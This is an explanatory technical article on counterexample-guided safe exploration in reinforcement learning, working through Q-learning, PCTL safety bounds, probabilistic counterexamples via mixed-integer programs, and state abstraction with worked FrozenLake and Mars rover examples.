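# Counterexample-guided safe exploration in reinforcement learning when the dangers are unknown

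## Exploring without knowing where the dangers are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a stretch of road, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Over time it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The errors can be harmful. An agent that starts with no information about a cliff discovers the danger by driving off the edge, and with a plain learning algorithm it may do so many times before it stops.

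Counterexample-guided safe exploration is a technique for making those repeats rarer. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) developed it for agents that start without knowing where the dangers are. Their agent logs what it does in the real environment and condenses the log into a small model. If violations become too frequent, a verification program extracts a probabilistic counterexample, a small part of the model that is enough on its own to show a breach of the safety requirement. The agent then practises on that part in simulation before acting in the real environment again.

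### How the agent learns

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s, a, s′) that this action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Ji and Filieri also label states with words such as "goal" or "unsafe".

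In a simple example, a robot crosses a warehouse floor marked out in squares. Its state is the square it is on, and its actions are moves in the four directions. Its wheels sometimes slip, and it receives a reward for reaching the loading dock. A policy specifies which action the robot takes in each square.

The robot knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards. Q-learning, the algorithm that Ji and Filieri extend, works without them. It keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action, the Q-value, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. After each step the agent revises one entry:

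Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The new evidence, in brackets, is the reward just received plus the value of the best action a′ in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards this evidence. The discount factor γ gives distant rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value.

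An invented example shows why an agent repeats its mistakes. In a square beside a stairwell, a robot values "north" at 0.5 and "east" at 0.2, and α is 0.1. It goes north, falls, and receives a penalty of −1. The fall ends the attempt, so there is no next-state value to add. The new value of north is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, which is still higher than east's. A second fall lowers it to 0.215 and a third to about 0.09, so the robot prefers east only after three falls. Squares further back take longer to correct, because each update passes the loss back by only one step. A larger α would speed this up, but the estimates would then jump whenever the wheels slipped.

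The agent also has to try actions that look bad, since its estimates may be wrong. It therefore picks a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. The proof that Q-learning finds an optimal policy in a finite MDP requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the step into the stairwell. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that such random exploration may constantly crash a helicopter that is learning to fly.

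When there are too many states to list, as with positions on a continuous map, a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its current estimate and the bracketed quantity in the update above.

### What counts as safe

"Safe exploration" has a strict sense and a looser one. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) use the strict sense in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, requiring every policy the agent tries during learning to be safe, as well as the final one. According to the Delft thesis *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, most agents designed for learning under constraints guarantee safety only once learning is over. Ji and Filieri use the looser sense and aim to make violations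 during learning less frequent.

They write their safety requirement as

P≤λ [F unsafe]

The formula means that the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state is at most λ. It is written in PCTL, a logic for describing how likely events are over time. F stands for "finally", and the designer picks λ, which is above 0 and at most 1. The formula says "eventually" because a state can break no rule yet make a later violation unavoidable, as when a truck is a few metres from a wall at full speed. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction between states that satisfy the constraints now and states from which the policy will keep satisfying them.

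Ji and Filieri set λ, the highest failure probability they allow, to 0.2 in three of their four test environments and to 0.35 in the fourth. An agent can therefore fail one attempt in five and still count as "safe", a rate that would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

The formula bounds the maximum probability over all possible policies, including one that steers for the stairwell. During learning, the agent's own behaviour matters instead, and Ji and Filieri monitor how often its attempts end in a violation. For one fixed policy, the probability of a violation is what Geibel and Wysotzki called risk in 2005, according to García and Fernández: the probability that a run from a given state ends in an error state. García and Fernández themselves instead call a state risky when it lies too far from every state the agent already knows.

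Much of the related work uses a different form, in which the expected total cost of an attempt must stay below a budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is one example. The two forms coincide if entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and ends the attempt, and everything else has a cost of 0, because the expected total cost is then the probability of a violation.

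### What "no prior knowledge" leaves in place

Ji and Filieri don't give their agent a layout, transition probabilities or a list of dangers. It learns that a state is unsafe by entering it, and until then it treats the state as safe to explore. Their method still relies on several assumptions.

The agent must recognise a violation when one happens, so someone has to define violations beforehand and supply a detector for them. This is trivial on a grid, but it would be a large part of the work in a chemical plant where damage shows hours later. The labels also never change, so a square that was once unsafe stays unsafe. This suits fixed dangers such as a stairwell, but a passing forklift can be handled only if the designer makes its position part of the state, which multiplies the number of states. The set of actions is also finite, such as four directions, whereas a real vehicle has a continuous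 range of steering angles.

The most important assumption is the last one, that an episode (one attempt from the initial state) ends when the agent enters an unsafe state, and a new episode then begins. Ji and Filieri introduce the ending as a simplification without loss of generality, which is true for counting violations. But the restart assumes that the agent can recover from entering an unsafe state, and a crashed helicopter, for example, can't take off again by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, the property that the agent can get from any state to any other, or informally, that it can eventually recover from any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists periodic resets among the ways in which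 learning theory assumes that all errors are recoverable.

The method doesn't work for dangers that can be met only once, because an agent destroyed by its first violation cannot practise on what went wrong. It suits harms that are costly but repeatable, such as a dented bumper or a ruined test run, where someone can put the machine back at the start.

### Why some violations are unavoidable

Suppose the warehouse robot comes to its first fork. One of the two corridors contains a stairwell, but the robot has tried neither corridor and can't observe any difference between them. Let p be the probability that its algorithm picks left. The robot falls with probability p if the stairwell is on the left, and with probability 1 − p if it is on the right. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so for every algorithm there is a building in which the robot falls on its first choice at least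 half the time.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues present a version of this as the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The robot can rely on standing still to avoid the risk only if it already knows that standing still is safe, and a robot that stands still never reaches the dock. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give their agent a default action that is known to be harmless. They prove that this is not enough when every situation the agent meets is far from familiar ones, because the agent then has no cautious way to find out where acting is worthwhile. They also prove that if losses can be arbitrarily large, a single careless first trial can have an infinite expected loss.

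Other researchers reach the same conclusion in their own settings. Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed" because no policy can be certified as safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show that, in general, an algorithm must either consult a mentor forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

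The argument rules out a guarantee of zero violations, but the number can still be small. At the fork, one fall shows the agent which way is dangerous. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, worked this out for slot machines, some of which do damage. Their simplest rule is to drop a machine for good the first time it does harm, so each unsafe machine harms the agent at most once. If a machine does damage with probability μ per pull, the agent needs 1/μ pulls on average to find out, or three pulls for a machine that does damage one time in three. The expected number of pulls on unsafe machines therefore has a fixed limit, however long the agent plays.

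That rule works because it allows no damage. If the tolerance is above zero, as with λ, one bad outcome no longer proves a breach. The agent has to collect several outcomes and test them statistically, which exposes it to more danger. Another problem in an MDP is that the fatal action may come many steps before the violation.

Repeated catastrophes do not stop on their own either. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on three Atari games in which they had declared certain outcomes catastrophic. With no oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. A second group received a large penalty for every catastrophe, which in two of the games was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode. Catastrophes became much rarer, but the rate never appeared to approach zero. In Pong, this was because the network forgot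 what it had learned about the penalty as it trained on other experience, and the agent had to cause catastrophes again to relearn it. A table of Q-values does not forget in this way, but learning can still be slow, as the stairwell arithmetic shows. Forgetting and slow learning are both reasons to rehearse known dangers outside the real environment.

### What earlier methods were given

To get past the fork without falling, the robot needs information that distinguishes the corridors. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) provides it by assuming that safety varies smoothly. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must not fall below a threshold h and can change by at most L per unit of distance. If a rover has established the value at a visited state s′, an unvisited state s at distance d is safe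 whenever r(s′) − L · d ≥ h. The rover moves there if it also has a safe way back, then measures again to extend the known safe region outward. The assumption fails at a cliff, where safety drops abruptly.

Most earlier methods relied on at least one such form of prior knowledge or expert help. Turchetta and colleagues also assumed known dynamics (where each of the rover's moves leads) and a starting set of states known to be safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) still starts from such a set. Other researchers gave the agent the exact safety constraint, so it only had to learn the reward. In other work, experts supplied the knowledge. García and Fernández began from a safe but mediocre baseline policy, and Saunders and colleagues had a person watch the first four and a half hours of play and block every catastrophic move. In 2026, Vignola and colleagues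 still require a prior model with a known bound on its error and at least one policy that is safe under every environment the model allows, while Wendl, As and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, begin with a cautious policy. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) needs a safe set defined in advance.

Acquiring such knowledge can itself involve safety violations. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes initial data for its first model of the dynamics, which for one walking task consisted of 4,000,000 interactions collected without safety constraints. This is harmless if a simulator can produce the data, but otherwise the accidents still happen, just earlier, during data collection.

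### Two meanings of "offline"

Ji and Filieri alternate online phases, in which the agent acts in the real environment, with offline phases, in which it trains on recorded experience and a violation does no harm. This differs from what is usually called offline reinforcement learning, where the learner never acts while it learns and instead receives a fixed dataset that some other policy produced, such as years of logged decisions by human operators. The main difficulty there is that errors in the estimated values compound. Each update takes the maximum value over all actions in the next state, including actions that the dataset hardly contains. The values of those actions are guesses, and taking the maximum tends to select the ones that are too high. Further updates spread these overestimates to earlier states, and the learner cannot correct them by trying the actions.

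In Ji and Filieri's offline phases, the agent trains on its own log. The log grows with every online phase, and the agent soon returns to the real environment, where it can discover that a value is wrong. DQN already stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists this technique, called experience replay, among the ideas that stabilise the network. Ji and Filieri's agent instead replays transitions that fit a counterexample, so it practises on the routes that have been leading it into danger. Because the log contains only what the agent has already experienced, its first fall into each hazard still happens online.

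## The frozen lake: computing a probabilistic counterexample

FrozenLake is a grid game in OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. The agent has to cross a frozen lake to a goal square without falling into a hole. Ji and Filieri use the 8 × 8 version with slippery ice. With probability 1/3 the agent moves in the direction it chose, and otherwise it slides at a right angle to that direction, with probability 1/3 for each side.

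The whole lake is too large to work out on paper, but two squares of it are enough to show the computation. The agent starts on square s0. To the right of s0 is s1, which has the goal to its right and a hole below it. All the other sides are edges, and an agent that runs into an edge stays where it is. For now the agent has only one action, "right", which gives the model five transitions:

| From | To | Probability |
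|---|---|---|
| s0 | s1 | 1/3 |
| s0 | s0 | 2/3 |
| s1 | goal | 1/3 |
| s1 | hole | 1/3 |
| s1 | s1 | 1/3 |

This example takes the probabilities as given, whereas Ji and Filieri's agent estimates them from its log.

### Checking the requirement

A probabilistic model checker is a program that computes whether a model satisfies a formula. Besides F, a PCTL formula can contain "X a", meaning that a holds in the next state, or "a U b" ("a until b"), meaning that b eventually holds and a holds at every step before that. "F b" is short for "true U b". The requirement for the strip is P≤0.35 [F hole], with the same limit Ji and Filieri set for the full lake.

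Let p(s) be the probability of eventually falling into the hole from state s. It is 1 at the hole and 0 at the goal, and the other two values follow from the transitions:

p(s1) = 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · p(s1)

p(s0) = 1/3 · p(s1) + 2/3 · p(s0)

The first equation gives p(s1) = 1/2. The second gives p(s0) = p(s1), because the agent may get stuck at s0 for a while but eventually slides on to s1. The probability of falling in is therefore 1/2, and the model violates the requirement.

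If a state offers several actions, the checker computes the right-hand side for each action and keeps the largest result. Value iteration is a common way to solve the equations. The checker sets p to 1 in the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else, then applies the equations repeatedly. After n rounds, p(s0) is the highest probability of falling in during the first n moves. On the strip it is 0 after one round, then 0.11, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.37, so five rounds are enough to prove that the probability exceeds the 0.35 limit.

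### Why one bad path is not enough

A single path into the hole would refute the requirement "never enter the hole", but it may not be enough to refute a bound on the probability of entering it. The most direct path, from s0 to s1 to the hole, has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or about 11%, which is below the 35% the designer tolerates.

Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, defined a counterexample as a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than λ, where each path stops at the first unsafe state it reaches. To find the smallest such set, they collect the most probable paths first. They replace each transition probability with its negative logarithm, so that multiplying probabilities along a path becomes adding lengths. The most probable path is then the shortest one, and standard route-finding algorithms can list paths from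 shortest to longest until their total probability passes λ.

On the strip, a path that stays i extra times at s0 and j extra times at s1 has probability 1/9 · (2/3)^i · (1/3)^j. The most probable paths are:

| Extra stays at s0 | Extra stays at s1 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.235 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.272 |
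| 3 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.329 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.351 |

The counterexample needs five paths at λ = 0.3, seven at λ = 0.35, and eighteen at λ = 0.45, even though the model has only two squares. If the requirement were a probability strictly below 1/2, no finite set of paths would refute it, because the probabilities of all the paths add up to exactly 1/2 and those of any finite set add up to less. Han and colleagues give a similar example with a single loop.

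One path can be enough for a counterexample when the environment is more predictable, although *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) still defines counterexamples as sets of paths. In the paper's example, a robot moves as intended with probability 0.9, and its probability of failure must stay below 0.3. A controller that always moves right takes the robot off the grid on the fourth move. That path alone has probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which exceeds the limit.

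But the number of paths grows quickly in models with many random choices. Han and colleagues studied a protocol in which computers in a ring elect a leader at random, and found that the number of paths can grow doubly exponentially with parameters such as the number of computers. They shortened the lists of paths by writing them as regular expressions, in which a star means "any number of times". Every fall on the strip has the form s0 s0\* s1 s1\* hole, where each loop appears only once.

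### From paths to a sub-model

The alternative is to keep a piece of the model. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2013), in *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, call such a piece a critical sub-system if the probability of reaching an unsafe state without leaving it exceeds λ. The calculation counts any run that leaves the sub-system as safe, so it cannot overestimate the danger. If the probability is above λ in the sub-system, it is also above λ in the full model.

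The strip has few enough transitions to compare the relevant sub-models directly:

| Transitions kept | Number | Probability of the hole from s0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 1/2 |
| All except s1 to goal | 4 | 1/2 |
| All except s1 to goal and the loop at s1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| All except s1 to goal and the loop at s0 | 3 | 1/6 |
| Only s0 to s1 and s1 to hole | 2 | 1/9 |

At λ = 0.35 the smallest counterexample has four transitions. It omits the transition to the goal, which doesn't contribute to the probability of falling in. At λ = 0.3 three transitions are enough. Without the loop at s1 the agent has only one chance to slide into the hole, so the probability of falling in is 1/3, which is still above 0.3. The loop at s0 is still needed because without it most runs would count as safe before they reached s1.

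The four-transition sub-model is also a counterexample at λ = 0.45, where the list contained eighteen paths. It refutes the bound "strictly below 1/2" as well, which no finite list of paths can do. Ji and Filieri's agent can also practise in the sub-model.

Wimmer and colleagues used counterexamples differently, to help engineers debug systems written in the input language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. One command in that language can produce thousands of transitions, so they looked for the smallest set of commands that together cause the violation. To repair the system, the engineer has to change at least one of those commands. Ji and Filieri give every transition its own label, so the same method minimises the number of transitions instead of commands.

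Wimmer and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of commands is NP-complete, so in practice the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014) note in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* that ordinary model checking produces a counterexample as a by-product, but probabilistic model checking needs a dedicated algorithm.

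### The mixed-integer program

Ji and Filieri's algorithm is a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and the objective and all the constraints are linear. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems. The program has these variables:

- π(s, a) is 1 if the counterexample uses action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.
- x(s, a, s′) is 1 if the counterexample includes the transition from s to s′ under a, and 0 otherwise.
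- p(s), between 0 and 1, is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s inside the counterexample.
- p(s, a, s′) is the part of p(s) that comes through the transition to s′.

The objective is to minimise

Σ ω(s, a, s′) · x(s, a, s′) − c · p(s0)

where each weight ω is the price of including a transition. If all the weights are 1, the sum is simply the number of transitions. The second term breaks ties, so that among equally cheap sub-models the solver prefers the most dangerous. The main constraints are:

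| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p(s0) > λ | The sub-model breaks the safety requirement. |
| p(s) = 1 for unsafe s | At an unsafe state the violation has already happened. |
| Σ π(s, a) ≤ 1, summed over a | The counterexample uses at most one action in each safe state. |
| p(s) ≤ Σ π(s, a), summed over a | A safe state where it uses no action contributes no danger. |
| p(s, a, s′) ≤ x(s, a, s′) | A transition outside the counterexample contributes nothing. |
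| p(s, a, s′) ≤ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′) | A transition contributes at most its own probability times the danger at its destination. |
| p(s) ≤ 1 − π(s, a) + Σ p(s, a, s′), summed over s′ | If the counterexample uses a in s, the danger at s is at most the sum of these contributions. |

The term 1 − π(s, a) makes the last constraint apply only to actions that the counterexample uses. For any other action, the term equals 1, and the constraint has no effect because p(s) can't exceed 1.

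On the strip with λ = 0.35, suppose the solver includes every transition except the one to the goal. The transition to the hole contributes at most 1/3 to p(s1) and the loop at s1 contributes at most p(s1)/3, so p(s1) ≤ 1/2. The same steps give p(s0) ≤ 1/2, which allows a value above 0.35. If the solver also drops the loop at s1, the upper limit on p(s0) falls to 1/3, which is too low to satisfy the first constraint.

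### Loops that lead nowhere

These constraints have a loophole when the agent can choose among all four directions. If it chooses "left" at s0, it runs into an edge whether it goes straight or slides, so it stays at s0 with probability 1. The constraints then reduce to p(s0) ≤ p(s0), which every number satisfies. The solver could set p(s0) to 1 and return this one transition as a counterexample, although an agent that keeps choosing "left" never reaches the hole.

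Wimmer and colleagues close the loophole with two more sets of variables. A flag t(s, a, s′), which is 0 or 1, marks one outcome of an action, and a number r(s) between 0 and 1 ranks the states. The extra constraints are:

π(s, a) = Σ t(s, a, s′), summed over s′

r(s) < r(s′) + 1 − t(s, a, s′)

They apply to what Wimmer and colleagues call problematic transitions. A state is problematic if one policy could reach an unsafe state from it while another could avoid unsafe states forever. An action is problematic if all its outcomes are problematic states. When the solver uses a problematic action, it must flag exactly one outcome, which must have a higher rank than the current state. A chain of flags therefore can't loop. It must end at an action that can lead out of the problematic states, or at a state with no selected action, where p is 0. The only outcome of "left" at s0 is s0 itself, which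 can't have a higher rank than itself, so the solver can't use that action.

In Ji and Filieri's appendix, these two constraints contain x(s, a, s′) in place of the flag t(s, a, s′). With x, the first constraint allows a problematic action to keep only one of its transitions in the counterexample. The effect is visible in the four actions at s1, each of which has three equally likely outcomes. The last column assumes that the agent chooses "right" at s0.

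| Action at s1 | Outcomes | Probability of falling in |
|---|---|---|
| right | goal, hole, s1 | 1/2 |
| down | hole, s0, goal | 1/2 |
| left | s0, hole, s1 | 1 |
| up | s1, s0, goal | 0 |

The agent can avoid the hole from either square by choosing "left" at s0 and "up" at s1. This makes "right" at s0 a problematic action, so the printed constraints would exclude either its loop or its transition to s1. Without the loop, p(s0) can reach at most 0.2, even if the agent chooses "left" at s1. A solver would then find no counterexample at λ = 0.35, although under one policy the agent is certain to fall in. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, since Ji and Filieri refer readers to Wimmer and colleagues for both constraints. Implementations based on the appendix should use the separate flags.

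### Choosing among counterexamples

With four directions, the strip has many counterexamples. At λ = 0.35, twelve sub-models have four transitions each and reach the hole with probability 1/2. They combine three equivalent ways of leaving s0 ("right", "up" and "down") with four ways of falling in from s1. If every transition has the same weight, the solver ranks all twelve equally.

Ji and Filieri look for the counterexample that the agent is most likely to follow. They set the weight of a transition to 1 minus the normalised Q-value of its state and action, so transitions under highly valued actions have low weights. When one state of the model represents many real states, they average the Q-value over those states. They describe this weighting for tabular Q-learning.

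Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has seen the goal a few times and has a normalised Q-value of 0.9 for "right" on both squares. At s1 it has 0.5 for "down" and 0.1 for "left". A counterexample that uses "right" twice has four transitions at 0.1 each, for a total of 0.4. The total is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 with "down" at s1, and 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0 with "left". The solver returns the first counterexample because it has the lowest total, so the agent practises on the mistake that its current Q-values favour.

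When weights are unequal, the sub-model with the lowest total weight is not always the smallest, and the tie-breaking term can widen the difference in size. Wimmer and colleagues require c to be below the smallest positive weight, so that extra danger can never offset the weight of an extra transition. Ji and Filieri set c to half of a number ω₀ that is larger than every weight. With the Q-values above, λ = 0.3 and ω₀ = 1.5, c is 0.75. Three transitions would be enough, but adding the loop at s1 raises p(s0) from 1/3 to 1/2. This improves the objective by 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.125, which exceeds the 0.1 penalty for the extra transition, so the solver adds the loop. The result is still a valid counterexample because the constraints are unchanged. One superfluous transition hardly matters for training, but an engineer who needs the smallest explanation should follow Wimmer and colleagues' rule.

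A single counterexample shows the agent only one way to fail. To find others, Ji and Filieri add blocking clauses, constraints that set x to 0 for transitions in earlier counterexamples, and run the solver again. On the strip, they could first block the transition from s1 to the hole under "right". The best remaining counterexample uses "down" at s1. After a second block, the only remaining counterexample uses "left", and after a third, the solver finds no solution because every way into the hole is blocked.

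A clause's usefulness depends on which transition it blocks. If the first clause had blocked the move from s0 to s1 under "right", the solver could have switched to "up" at s0, which has the same effect, and kept "right" at s1. The second counterexample would then have repeated the same fall. Ji and Filieri add their clauses in random order and generate several counterexamples each time, so the counterexamples are less likely to all be nearly identical.

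### The worst policy and the agent's own policy

The safety requirement limits the maximum probability of falling in over all policies. On the strip with four directions this maximum is 1, because an agent that chooses "right" at s0 and "left" at s1 keeps going until it falls in. But an agent that chooses "up" at s1 never falls in and always reaches the goal. Even if a learner found this policy and followed it forever, the model would still break the requirement for every λ below 1, because the maximum depends only on the environment and not on the policy the agent learns.

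The maximum makes sense in the field it comes from. Szekeres, Marussy and Majzik (2024), in *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that reliability engineers use the open choices in an MDP to represent unknown factors and then compute the worst case. This is reasonable when nobody knows how a component will behave. In reinforcement learning, however, the open choices are the agent's own actions, and the agent is trying to choose them well. Ji and Filieri switch to this reading when they prove that learning converges to a maximal-reward policy that "satisfies" the requirement, if one exists. Here, "satisfies" can only refer to the failure probability of that one policy.

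Because of the gap between the two readings, the model checker's verdict isn't a useful trigger for the offline phase, since on a map like this one it would trigger constantly. Ji and Filieri use the agent's observed failures instead. By the time these failures trigger an offline phase, a counterexample is almost always available, but its existence doesn't show that the agent's current policy is at fault.

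The strip also shows how a counterexample can differ from what the agent actually does. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the agent chooses "right" on both squares. It falls in half the time, which is within the limit, but a run of bad luck could still set off the alarm. No sub-model with "right" or "down" at s1 has a probability of falling in above 1/2, so the solver has to use "left" there, however low its Q-value is. The agent then spends its offline phase unlearning a move that it hardly ever makes. The Q-value weights affect only the choice among sub-models that exceed λ, so they reduce the difference but don't eliminate it.

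The result is much more informative if the model passes the check, because no policy, even one that explores at random, can then have a failure probability above λ in the model. If the agent still kept failing more often than that, the model would have to be wrong or incomplete.

One alternative is to check the policy the agent follows. With the policy fixed, each state has only one action, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) uses this kind of reduction to find counterexamples for MDPs.

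That paper still starts from the requirement over all policies, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues check one candidate controller at a time, which takes only polynomial time. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann also verify a single given policy, a neural network. On the strip, this kind of check would give 1/2 for an agent that chooses "right" at s1 and 0 for one that chooses "up", so only the first agent would have anything to practise.

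A learning agent is hard to check this way because every update to its Q-values can change its policy, and it also makes random moves. Suppose the agent prefers "right" at s0 and "up" at s1 but picks a random direction 10% of the time. At s1 it falls into the hole with probability 0.025 per move and reaches the goal with probability 0.325. Its other moves only delay the outcome, so it ends up in the hole in 0.025/0.35 of its attempts, or about 7%. Checking only its preferred actions would give a probability of 0, while the check over all policies gives 1.

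## The Mars rover: building a small model from the agent's experience

A model checker needs a finite list of states. In FrozenLake the squares can serve as states, but MarsRover, another of Ji and Filieri's test environments, has no such list. The agent is a rover on a satellite map of Melas Chasma, part of a canyon system on Mars, and its state is its exact position, a pair of real numbers. It chooses up, down, left or right and travels a random distance between 0 and 10 units, plus a little noise. It almost never returns to exactly the same point, so in a table with one row per position, nearly every row would record a single visit.

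*Logically-Constrained Neural Fitted Q-Iteration* (2018) had already used this setting, with a rover that takes steps of random length in Melas Chasma. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (2021) treats the red land there as unsafe, and red means high ground on the map in *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019). The boundary of the unsafe region therefore follows the terrain's irregular contours.

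Ji and Filieri call an exact position a concrete state and a region of the map an abstract state. To build a finite model from the rover's log, they draw boxes around the unsafe positions, count how often the rover moved from one region to another, and merge neighbouring regions that behave alike.

### Boxes around the dangers

At first the model treats the whole map as safe. Each time the rover enters unsafe land, the log gains one unsafe point. A single point has no area, so the rover would almost never hit it again, and the algorithm wraps it in an axis-aligned box with sides at least d long. Ji and Filieri set d to 1 in the discrete-state environments and to 0.01 in the continuous ones.

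The list of boxes would soon grow long if each accident had its own, so the algorithm looks for the fewest boxes that together contain every known unsafe point and at most a fraction f of the known safe points. The model can therefore count safe land as unsafe, but it never counts a known unsafe point as safe.

Here is an invented log with positions rounded to whole numbers. U marks an unsafe point, s marks a safe point the rover has visited, and a dot marks a point it has never visited.

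```
y
6   .  s  s  s  s  s
5   s  .  .  .  U  s
4   s  s  .  U  .  s
3   s  .  U  .  s  s
2   s  U  s  .  .  s
1   s  s  s  s  .  .

    1  2  3  4  5  6   x
```

The four unsafe points lie on a diagonal ridge, and there are 20 safe points. With d = 0.5, the unsafe point at (2, 2) becomes a square from 1.75 to 2.25 in both directions. A single box from 1.75 to 5.25 in both directions covers the whole ridge, but it also contains the safe points (3, 2), (2, 4) and (5, 3), which are 15% of the total. A stricter limit requires more boxes:

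| Limit f | Fewest boxes | Range of each box, the same in x and y | Safe points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 1.75–5.25 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1.75–3.25; 3.75–5.25 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 1.75–2.25; 2.75–3.25; 3.75–5.25 | 0 of 20 |

The boxes also contain places the rover has never visited, such as (5, 4), which lies in a box in all three rows. The model treats these places as unsafe too. This is a guess, but it is useful if the ridge extends beyond the four points where the rover hit it.

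Computer scientists call this kind of problem red-blue set cover. *Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Geometric Red Blue Set Cover* (2015) attributes to Carr and colleagues a version in which the chosen sets must contain all the blue elements and at most a given number of red ones. Here the unsafe points are blue and the safe points are red. The paper also studies a more general version that also limits how many sets can be chosen, which is closer to the problem Ji and Filieri solve.

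The problem is hard even without any tolerance for error. *Approximability of (Simultaneous) Class Cover for Boxes* (Cardinal, Dallant and Iacono, 2021) proves that covering all the points of one colour and none of the other with the fewest boxes is APX-hard. This means there is a fixed factor greater than 1 such that no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within that factor of the smallest number of boxes, unless P = NP. Ji and Filieri use branch and bound, which searches through combinations of boxes and abandons a line of search as soon as it can't beat the best solution so far. This finds the minimum but can take a very long time on a large log.

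For the case without tolerance, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) describes a greedy method that needs less computation. At each step, it picks the box that contains the most uncovered points. If s boxes are enough to cover p points, the greedy method needs at most s · ln(p) + 1. For 100 unsafe points that four boxes could cover, it may use up to 19.

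Ji and Filieri set f to 0.05 in three environments and to 0.15 in MarsRover. They note that neither boxes nor other shapes with straight edges can fit its unsafe terrain exactly. A close fit would take many boxes. Suppose, for example, that everything below the diagonal of a square plot is unsafe and that the rover has visited the safe half evenly. The boxes covering the unsafe half then form a staircase that extends past the diagonal. With n boxes, the best staircase wrongly covers 1/n of the safe half, so an f of 0.15 requires 7 boxes and an f of 0.05 requires 20. The real map has many such edges. Extra boxes also make the model larger and slow down the mixed-integer program that extracts counterexamples.

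### Counting moves and merging regions

The edges of the boxes divide the map into regions, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities between regions by counting. If the rover chose "right" 40 times in one region and 10 of those moves took it to a second region, the estimate for that transition is 0.25.

Cutting boxes out of the map also splits the safe land around them, so the model has far more regions than it needs. Ji and Filieri merge two neighbouring regions if they have the same label and, for every action, their probabilities of moving to safe land and to unsafe land each differ by at most ε. With only two labels, this means comparing the two regions' chances that the next move ends in unsafe land. They set ε to 0.05 in MarsRover and to 0.01 elsewhere.

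Suppose a wide stretch of unsafe land begins at x = 30, and the rover has visited the land to its left evenly. Its steps are between 0 and 10 units long, and the noise is left out here. The algorithm has cut the safe land into strips 5 units wide:

| Strip | Chance that "right" ends in unsafe land |
|---|---|
| x from 10 to 15 | 0 |
| x from 15 to 20 | 0 |
| x from 20 to 25 | 0.25 |
| x from 25 to 30 | 0.75 |

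The other three actions are harmless in all four strips. The first two strips merge and the last two stay separate. The algorithm then repeats the comparison with the merged regions until no more pairs can be merged. Large safe areas shrink to a few states, while the land next to a danger, where the agent has the most to practise, keeps its detail.

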